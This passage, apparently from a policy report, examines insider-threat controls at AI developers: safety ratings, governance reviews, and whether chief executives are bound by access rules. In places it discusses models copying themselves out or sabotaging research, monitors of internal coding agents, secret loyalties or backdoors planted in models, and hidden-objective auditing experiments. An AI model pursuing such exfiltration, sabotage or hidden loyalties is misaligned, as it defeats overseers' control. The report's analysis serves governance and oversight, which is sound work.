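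Insider-threat programmes first appear at the third of the new levels, which the researchers think developers could probably start on now. At the top two levels, they expect measures such as restrictions on travel by a developer's researchers, so the limits reported at DeepSeek are less odd than they may have seemed. But travel limits alone would leave a company far short of those levels, which also involve shielded facilities and government-standard vetting.

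The study describes what each security level would require but does not assess how close any developer is to meeting it. It shows that a company could protect its weights well and still be badly exposed to staff who take other secrets. The documents Linwei Ding took from Google were closer to those secrets than to weights.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known public rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Staff at the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, collected public documents and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they chose. Each company's overall grade is the average of its domain grades.

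| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

None of the 37 indicators specifically covers which employees can copy or change a model. One covers monitoring during internal use, but that monitoring is for misaligned models. Three cover whistleblowing, which is relevant to insider risk because colleagues often notice something first. RAND cites US defence research on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest. But the index grades whistleblowing channels mainly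 as a way to raise concerns about the company, and a company with a good channel could still have very loose controls on access to its weights.

The institute says it leaves this subject out because companies rarely disclose how much they invest in protecting weights. The 2025 study of the White House commitments scored the same lack of disclosure as zero. Leaving the subject out is fairer to companies that have good reasons not to disclose, but it also means that companies aren't penalized for withholding the information.

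The survey's questions are better than the grades reflect. One is about which safeguards a company requires before most of its teams can use a new model. The options include logging all internal use for at least 30 days, and giving staff "helpful-only" models (versions trained without refusals) only for a limited time and a legitimate research need. This restriction on helpful-only models is close to least privilege for misuse. Four of the nine companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, didn't return the survey.

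OpenAI's reply to a related question, about testing before internal use, dealt mainly with risks from models rather than from employees. It wrote that internal use of a model with strong hacking abilities deserves attention, "not because of misuse", but because the model might copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research. It then described a monitor that reads everything its internal coding agents do. The monitor also flags breaches of security policy, so it might catch a dishonest employee who works through an agent. The reply doesn't address an employee who asks the model for something dangerous.

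The survey also asked how much of each safety framework was in operation. OpenAI answered that implementation was in progress, Anthropic and Meta said theirs was substantially complete, and Google said version 3.1 of its framework was fully implemented. Google's answer covers only the safeguards "required by the policy and the risks we have detected". The policy presents its insider measures as examples, so Google could truthfully give this answer without having an insider-risk team.

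### What the grades hide

Anthropic has the highest overall grade and a B+ for sharing information. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about ten weeks before Anthropic disclosed that roughly 50,000 contractors had used its models without biological filters. The panel therefore graded the company without knowing about its largest known access-control failure. The effect on Anthropic's grades in the next edition is hard to predict, since the failure should lower one grade and the frank account of it might raise another.

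Google received a C even though it has disclosed no approval rule for access to its own weights. The index doesn't cover Amazon or Microsoft, so neither has a grade, though Amazon has described its staff permissions more directly than Google or Meta.

Low grades can mislead in the same way. DeepSeek's F partly reflects its lack of a published safety framework. The grade does not show that DeepSeek's engineers can freely copy unreleased models, and they may face tighter limits than some of their American counterparts.

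### Three other comparisons

METR's comparison of twelve companies' safety policies, last revised in December 2025, sorts passages under common headings and marks whether each element is present, but gives no scores. Readers can compare the wording directly, which is more useful than a grade, but a detailed access rule and a vague sentence get the same mark. The December edition uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google's, both of which the companies have since replaced.

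SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, ranks companies' published frameworks on how they identify, analyse and treat risks and assign responsibility for them. Controls on access to weights would come under treatment, which includes containment. The Future of Life Institute used these indicators in its own index but left the scoring to its panel. It dates SaferAI's latest update to July 2026. In this kind of rating, a company gets credit for a control only if its framework mentions it, even if the company already applies it.

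AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, has a wider scope and evaluates what companies do to prevent catastrophic risks. Its last update, on 15 September 2025, predates Anthropic's Risk Reports, OpenAI's governance framework and Google's Security Level 2+, so it shouldn't count as a judgement on any of them.

### GovAI's reviews of Anthropic and Google

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, researchers at GovAI, reviewed version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. They point out that earlier versions required protection at RAND's SL4 for more capable models, while the new version only recommends it to the industry. Anthropic still commits to ASL-3 whatever its rivals do, but that standard does not cover threats from sophisticated insiders, who have the most access.

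Williams and Freund welcome another clause, under which Anthropic will try to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same. The clause is a good idea, but it will rarely help with staff access while companies publish so little about it. For example, OpenAI could have an excellent system for approving copies of weights, and Anthropic would have no obvious way to find out.

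They were particularly concerned that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. They also complained that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework", which matters more for judging the insider controls. The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if Anthropic has redacted it significantly and the model is "highly capable", meaning roughly that it could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams in strategically important fields. Redacting caveats on six of ten security controls, as Anthropic did in the August report, would not on its own trigger a review. Even so, the two ended up more positive than they began, partly because they would rather have an honest account of what Anthropic can do than a promise it won't keep.

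*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a personal review by another member of GovAI's team, praises the new attention to insiders. It is much more critical of the governance section, which doesn't specify who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The Future of Life Institute's index makes a similar criticism.

Someone at Google has to decide which Security Level 2+ measures to adopt and whether security no worse than a rival's is good enough. If that person is also responsible for shipping the next Gemini, they have a reason to prefer insider controls that require fewer approvals and allow faster access.

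### Telling regulators instead

Delaney and colleagues at IAPS give the most complete list of what a developer should report about insiders. They divide the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

Means covers how much more harm an insider could do with an internal model than with one already on sale. If the difference is negligible, loose access to the model's answers matters less. For motive, a developer would describe how it vets people in high-risk roles, how many it flagged for concerning behaviour, and every breach of security rules, whether or not anyone meant harm. The items under opportunity are the ones most conspicuously missing from public documents:

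- how many employees and contractors can query a model, retrain it or reach its weights, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable
- how many can use versions with reduced safety filters
- whether the company logs every interaction and searches the logs for unusual patterns
- the results of break-in tests that assume an insider has help from a foreign intelligence service

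Delaney and colleagues want companies to give most of this information to regulators in confidence, which would leave public raters with about as much to go on as they have now. The Future of Life Institute can't grade what companies don't disclose publicly, and the proposal would give companies a respectable reason never to do so. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing a short finding, for example that a company had reported its numbers and that they had fallen since the previous year. The scheme depends on the regulator having staff who can tell a good answer from a bad one, as Delaney and colleagues accept.

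Anthropic's practice somewhat weakens the case for withholding these details from malicious insiders. According to GovAI, the company shares unredacted Risk Reports with its "regular-clearance" staff, who can presumably read the caveats that Anthropic removed from the public version. The redactions may still hinder outside hackers, but they do little to keep the information from the insiders who could use it most easily.

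### Who has looked inside

Nearly all of these judgements are based on documents. RAND interviewed people who worked at AI companies, and the Future of Life Institute sent them a survey, but neither inspected a company's access records. When several raters agree about a company, they may all be relying on the same paragraph of its safety framework.

The few outside reviews have been narrow. Outside auditors reviewed Anthropic's ASL-3 controls at an early design stage, and METR reviewed part of the August 2026 Risk Report without checking the company's records. A third party also checks each year whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in its policy, but that check could confirm that the company published its reports on time without examining who copied a model. NCC Group's review of Amazon's Nitro system examined whether staff could reach protected data, but it covered only Amazon's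 staff and its cloud customers' data.

Many more outsiders test the models themselves before release. They study what a model can do and have no particular reason to ask who else in the company can use it. They also add to the number of people with unusual access. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it gave outside testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro a version without the filters relevant to their field, and that it did not log their prompts or the model's answers. It kept no logs in order to protect the testers' methods, which is reasonable, since a developer that can read the test questions could train its model to pass. But this also means Google would have no record if a tester misused the model.

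Google and OpenAI also make the final decision on what their own model reports include from outside testers. OpenAI lets some testers publish separately after a review for confidential material.

Anthropic committed in 2026 to embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company. They could produce better evidence than any of this if their remit covers staff access as well as models. An evaluator with access to the records could pick 50 approved requests for weights at random, check who approved each one and whether the permission expired on time, and look for copies of the weights that don't match any request.

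## Whether the controls bind founders and chief executives

Most developers have published nothing that specifies whether a chief executive's request for model weights would follow the same rules as anyone else's. Anthropic has made the clearest statement that it should.

### The CEO clause

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic says a developer of very advanced AI should be able to argue convincingly that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument has to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the developer's products, and for unauthorised changes to a model. Anthropic thinks this will probably require an internal usage policy, backed by controls or monitoring, that is hard for staff to circumvent, "up to and including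 the company's CEO".

If a chief executive asked an engineer for a model that does not refuse requests and used it to plan an attack on a rival, the developer would need some reason to think that the attempt would fail or that someone able to act would notice. This requirement goes much further than ASL-3, which does not cover sophisticated insiders.

But Anthropic has not promised to do this itself. The policy lists the company's own plans in one column of a table and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. The CEO clause is in the industry column, and Anthropic writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that a developer that stopped to add safeguards might fall behind less careful rivals. That is a serious argument about pausing development, but it is much weaker for this clause. Requiring a second person to approve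 the chief executive's requests would hardly slow a company down, and the rule would protect against the company's own leaders even if rivals didn't adopt it.

In the company column, Anthropic mentions insiders as part of its "eyes on everything" goal but doesn't name the CEO. A chief executive is an insider, so a literal reading includes him. Anthropic doesn't say who would receive an alert about him or whether he could have the search switched off.

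The recommendations could come closer to binding Anthropic in two situations. If Anthropic had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would require a strong safety argument along the lines of the industry column and delay development until it had that argument. If it had strong evidence that all its leading competitors could make such arguments, it would match or exceed their overall protection. Neither situation seems likely soon, since OpenAI and Google are close rivals and outsiders know little about any company's internal controls.

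Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, but a revision may be coming. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes a 2 November stock-market filing in which Anthropic said it was considering changes to keep the development of frontier models under human control. Such a change might require people to approve what a model does to build its successor, but it wouldn't necessarily specify which people, or whether one of them could act alone.

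### The threshold for the clause

The clause applies once AI can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up their work. Anthropic considers this threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, with further acceleration likely.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The company based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the threshold can depend on the pace of research across several models.

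Anthropic's reasoning implies that the industry now needs controls that bind chief executives. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would publish more, but it does not appear to have announced any new limit on its own leaders.

The determination also shows how much depends on who interprets the policy. In *METR's Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026)*, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, concluded from its public findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold (Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right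 now*).

When informed people disagree this much, the decision falls to whoever has the final say, which at Anthropic is largely the chief executive. The person the clause would restrain therefore has a large part in deciding when it applies. However, Anthropic made the determination before its current models clearly required it, which leaders trying to avoid the clause would be unlikely to do.

### Who approves what at Anthropic

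Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to each Risk Report. They also make "the ultimate determination" about whether the risk assessment is adequate and about any resulting plans for development or deployment. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board, receive the report afterwards. They have to approve it only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

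The rule requires approval from both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the officer is a member of staff. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the officer's job to its co-founder Jared Kaplan, who succeeded another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is also a co-founder, so both approvers were founders at that point. The policy doesn't name the current officer.

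A founder with a large stake and a strong reputation may find it easier to say no to Amodei than a hired manager would. But he may also share Amodei's views and interests so closely that he rarely wants to.

The policy also has a gap in how it handles complaints. If an employee complains that the Responsible Scaling Officer broke the policy, at least one recipient of the complaint must be a board member. No such rule covers complaints about the chief executive. Staff can choose a recipient other than the officer, but the alternative the policy guarantees is an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and that executive may well report to Amodei. The board gets quarterly updates on all complaints, so it should eventually hear of one about him, but that could take three months, and people he manages could be the first to judge it.

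Amodei can't rewrite the policy alone. He and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed the research threshold so that steady or slowing progress would not meet it, even if AI was making that progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic sensibly explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of a runaway process. But the change shows that leaders can, with the board's consent, move the point at which the strictest recommendations apply.

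*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the company's stock-market listing, the trust could choose four of the seven directors, and ordinary shareholders had elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. One of the trust's four seats was vacant, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. With six directors voting, he needed only two others to vote with him.

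Anthropic's listing documents gave the seven co-founders a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders use it to elect the directors the trust doesn't choose. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The trust's own special share elects a majority of the board and doesn't expire.

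Anthropic (2026) says the trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity in the company. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can also stop company decisions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, however, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and can overrule the trust if employees join them. According to loops, the agreement that governs the trust isn't public, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the trust could withstand such an attempt.

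In October 2026, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consisted of two outside directors (the head of Novartis and a former White House official), according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. A committee like this could ask to see every request an executive has made for weights or for a less restricted model, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether this one does. Without such records, the board's power to dismiss Amodei is of limited use against secret misuse, because the directors would first have to find out about it.

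### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI gives its chief executive a similar role but has a board committee with clearer powers. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, a group of staff advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

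Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was on the company's Safety and Security Committee when it was set up in May 2024. He left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent, with Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, as its chair, and gave it authority to delay a model's release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California made the committee's powers one of their conditions for letting OpenAI restructure in October 2025, so Altman would find it harder to abolish than an ordinary internal body.

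The committee's best-known power, however, is to delay releases, and a model that Altman used only inside the company might never come up for release. OpenAI's announcement of the committee didn't mention executives' access to weights or to less restricted models, although the committee's security remit is broad enough to cover that access.

Google is vaguer about who decides how to respond when a model nears a dangerous threshold. In early 2025, it named several internal councils that might approve the response. Later versions of its framework leave the decision to an appropriate "governance function" without naming anyone. Readers can't tell whether Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, belongs to it or could overrule it. They also can't tell how the framework would apply to Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder who returned to work on Gemini and who, with Larry Page, controls most of the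 votes at Google's parent company.

The New York Times reported in September 2025 that xAI had repeatedly changed Grok after its chief executive, Elon Musk, complained about the chatbot's answers. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer "idiotic" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version of Grok named low fertility rates instead.

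xAI blamed its prompt incidents of February and May 2025 on employees who had acted without approval. Nobody has suggested that the July change broke a rule. Musk owned and ran the company, so a change he wanted was an authorised one. A review process designed to catch unauthorised edits would have passed it, even if every reviewer had done the job properly.

An owner is entitled to decide what his product is like, and Musk made his complaint in public. The same authority would be much more dangerous if he used it secretly, for instance to have Grok favour his companies when a government official asked it for advice. California's SB 53 may not help, because its rule on model weights applies only to unauthorised acts. To bind a leader, a rule has to require that his orders be checked against something he can't change alone, such as a law, a board decision or a published description of how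 the model should behave.

### What Claude's constitution adds

In January 2026, Anthropic published Claude's constitution, a document it uses in training that describes how its models should behave. The constitution includes instructions for what the models should do if Anthropic itself is the wrongdoer.

By default, Anthropic's official processes have the final say on safety. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation, it should withdraw its help and become "safely passive and non-participatory". It should do the same if the official processes themselves are engaged in "extreme misconduct". Claude should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It shouldn't use deception or sabotage, or resist retraining or shutdown.

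Anthropic tries to train Claude to refuse even when the request comes from the company's own leaders. This has an advantage over requiring a colleague's approval, because Amodei can't threaten to fire Claude, and one copy of Claude may be doing work that once needed dozens of people.

Claude's refusal to help with misconduct leaves large gaps as a check on executives. Claude usually has only the information it is given, so an executive could divide a harmful project into tasks that each look ordinary, or falsely claim that the board had approved it. The constitution covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models but not every specialised one, and a helpful-only version exists that is designed not to refuse. Anyone with the authority to retrain Claude could also remove the refusal, and Claude is supposed to let them. Anthropic has good reason for this rule, since a model that resisted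 retraining whenever it suspected misconduct would be dangerous if it was mistaken.

The constitution therefore helps against a leader who misuses the standard version of Claude, but much less against one who can change the model. Anthropic also wrote that it maintains internal mechanisms to prevent its own official channels from training and deploying Claude harmfully. These would be the most relevant controls, but Anthropic didn't describe them.

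### Why silence might leave leaders unbound

The reasons to worry about silence come from how companies ordinarily run, and they apply even if every executive is honest. A leader can propose changes to the policy, influence who approves requests, and reassign or dismiss an approver who refuses. The leader may not need to do any of this, because subordinates often agree to what they think their leader wants.

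An invented case shows how these powers could combine. The chief executive of Larkfield wants a copy of an unreleased model on a machine that only he controls. The approval system sends his request to the head of infrastructure, who refuses. The following week he reorganises the department, and the new head of infrastructure approves the request. The log shows a valid request, a second person's approval and a permission that expired on time, so an auditor who checked only whether Larkfield had followed its rule would find nothing wrong.

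Employees at OpenAI have some reason to worry about what would happen to them if they refused an executive. Leopold Aschenbrenner said that his security memo to the board contributed to his dismissal in 2024, and the three researchers dismissed in October 2026 alleged retaliation. OpenAI disputes both accounts, and neither case involved refusing an executive's request for a model, but an approver who is worried about retaliation is unlikely to weigh those details.

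There are three good replies to this argument.

The approval rules may already cover leaders. Anthropic's 2025 rule applies to "any employee" who needs access to weights, and a chief executive is normally an employee. Software that enforces this kind of rule, such as OpenAI's AccessManager, checks an account's permissions whatever the owner's rank. To get around it, an executive would have to find someone to change the software or grant access another way, which would involve more people and probably leave a record. This is a strong protection against a leader who acts on impulse, but a weaker one against a leader who takes the time to appoint the people who maintain the system.

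Leaders may also have no access to begin with. A chief executive who spends his days with investors and governments doesn't need to copy weights, so under least privilege he wouldn't have permission to. Microsoft's limit on the weights of high-risk models to core research, safety and security teams would, on a literal reading, exclude most of its top executives. But this reasoning doesn't apply to founders who still do research, and a leader without access could still order someone else to change a model. A company could publish the sentence "No executive has access to model weights" without helping anyone steal them, but none of the main developers appears to have done so.

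Staff may also check a founder or chief executive by refusing an order or reporting it. Engineers with rare skills can easily find other jobs, and a company that lost many of them would be in serious trouble. California law protects some safety staff who report to the Attorney General, and Anthropic expanded its internal reporting channels in early 2026. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

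In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The episode shows that employees could defeat a decision made at the top of the company, and it suggests that a board can't count on staff to take its side. The employees' support for Altman doesn't show that he had done anything wrong or that they would have helped him if he had.

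### Three approvers and a persistent executive

Even a modest reluctance to refuse a superior can weaken an approval rule considerably. Suppose three people at Larkfield can approve access to weights, and each refuses an improper request 90% of the time when it comes from a peer but only 60% of the time when it comes from a superior.

If one approver is enough and the requester can ask all three in turn, the request fails only if all three refuse. A peer's chance of success is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and a superior's is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The table shows how other rules would change the result.

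| Larkfield's rule | A peer succeeds | A superior succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One approver, whom the system chooses | 10% | 40% |
| Any one of three | 27% | 78% |
| Any two of three | 3% | 35% |
| All three | 0.1% | 6% |

The second row is the worst case, and it describes any system that lets someone try another approver after a refusal. Adding approvers weakens the control unless a refusal is final, though it helps when one of them is on holiday. Requiring two approvals stops nearly every dishonest peer but still lets a superior through about a third of the time.

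Recording refusals would also help. If the first refusal automatically went to a board committee, a superior could succeed without alerting the committee only if the first person he asked agreed. The chance of that is 40%, which is still high but about half the 78% chance without automatic reporting.

The numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence favors Larkfield. Three people who report to the same executive face the same pressure, and once one has agreed, the others may feel foolish for refusing. However, approvers might resist more firmly if he asked for something as unusual as a full copy of the weights. The calculation also assumes that the executive doesn't replace anyone who refuses. If he did, he would almost certainly succeed.

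### Nuclear weapons and company accounts

People often compare multi-party approval with the US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons, under which nobody may be alone with a weapon or launch one alone. The comparison is less reassuring when the concern is the person at the top, because the rule stops a rogue officer from acting without a valid order but gives nobody a veto over the president, who has sole authority to order a launch. He would normally consult advisers, but none of them has to agree. The two officers at a missile site check only that the order is authentic.

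An approval rule at an AI company could work the same way, by confirming that a request really comes from the chief executive and then carrying it out. But the president has sole authority mainly because he might have only minutes to respond to an attack, whereas a chief executive who wants a copy of a model can wait for a board committee to meet. A delay like the one-day wait in RAND's SL4 benchmark could give a worried employee time to contact a director.

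Financial auditing offers a better model. Under the international standard on fraud, ISA 240, auditors must treat the possibility that managers will override controls as a significant risk in every company they audit, however honest the managers seem. They must also test entries in the accounts, look for bias in managers' estimates and check whether unusual transactions have a genuine business purpose.

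Each of these has a rough equivalent for model weights. An auditor could test a sample of executives' requests and every change to the list of approvers, and ask for the reason behind each exception. The auditor would do this at every company, so it wouldn't require accusing anyone. A listed company's auditors must presume that its chief executive might override the controls on its accounts, but the safety frameworks contain no similar presumption about the controls on a company's most dangerous models.

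Financial auditors also have legal protections. In the United States, a listed company's auditor answers to a committee of independent directors instead of to management, and someone who lies to the auditor can go to prison. Even so, auditors have missed large frauds. Reviewers of AI companies have much less protection. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that its reviewers had extensive access and could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That may well have been justified, but an outside reviewer of executives' access would need to be able to publish its main findings even if the executives objected.

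### The proposals in *AI-Enabled Coups*

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, contains the most detailed proposals for binding leaders. People who seize power have always needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. The report's central concern is that a leader may no longer need them if AI does their work. It describes a leader who commands AI systems loyal only to him, an insider who gives widely used systems a secret loyalty, and a small group that keeps the most capable models to itself.

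Staff can refuse harmful orders, but this check weakens as models take over more of a company's research, because fewer people have to agree to a harmful project or even hear about it. An engineer might balk at adding a backdoor that a model without refusals would add. That may be why Anthropic placed the CEO clause at the threshold for automated research, although the policy doesn't give this reason.

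One proposal is for developers to train models to refuse to help with coups and to keep these guardrails on models used inside the company. But safety researchers need versions without guardrails, so someone has to decide who may use them, and at most companies the chief executive has final authority over that decision.

The paper also recommends having outside experts audit models for secret loyalties and making security strong enough to stop insiders from tampering with the models. Auditing can work under favourable conditions. In an experiment Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. An auditor of a real company would therefore need similar access, which the company's leaders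 control. A carefully hidden loyalty might also be harder to find than an objective planted for an exercise, and a clean result could create false confidence.

Another proposal is that developers share both information about their models' capabilities and access to those capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has a decisive advantage. This conflicts with least privilege, because each additional group with access to a powerful model is another possible source of theft or misuse, as Anthropic's experience with contractors showed. Sharing information is safer than sharing access, and a board or regulator that knew which models existed could at least ask who was using them.

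The most basic objection is that leaders would have to impose these limits on themselves. Davidson and colleagues answer that nobody yet knows who will control the most powerful AI, so even powerful people have reason to support rules that would restrain whoever does. This argument is more persuasive to a company that fears its rivals than to one that expects to win, and it becomes less persuasive as the likely winner becomes clearer.

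Some leaders have accepted limited checks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators who have employee-like access, and proposes that legislation include them. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, he or a successor could end it. A law would make the evaluators harder to dismiss, but it would also give the government that appoints or licenses them information about the company's most powerful models, and Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people who might misuse those models.
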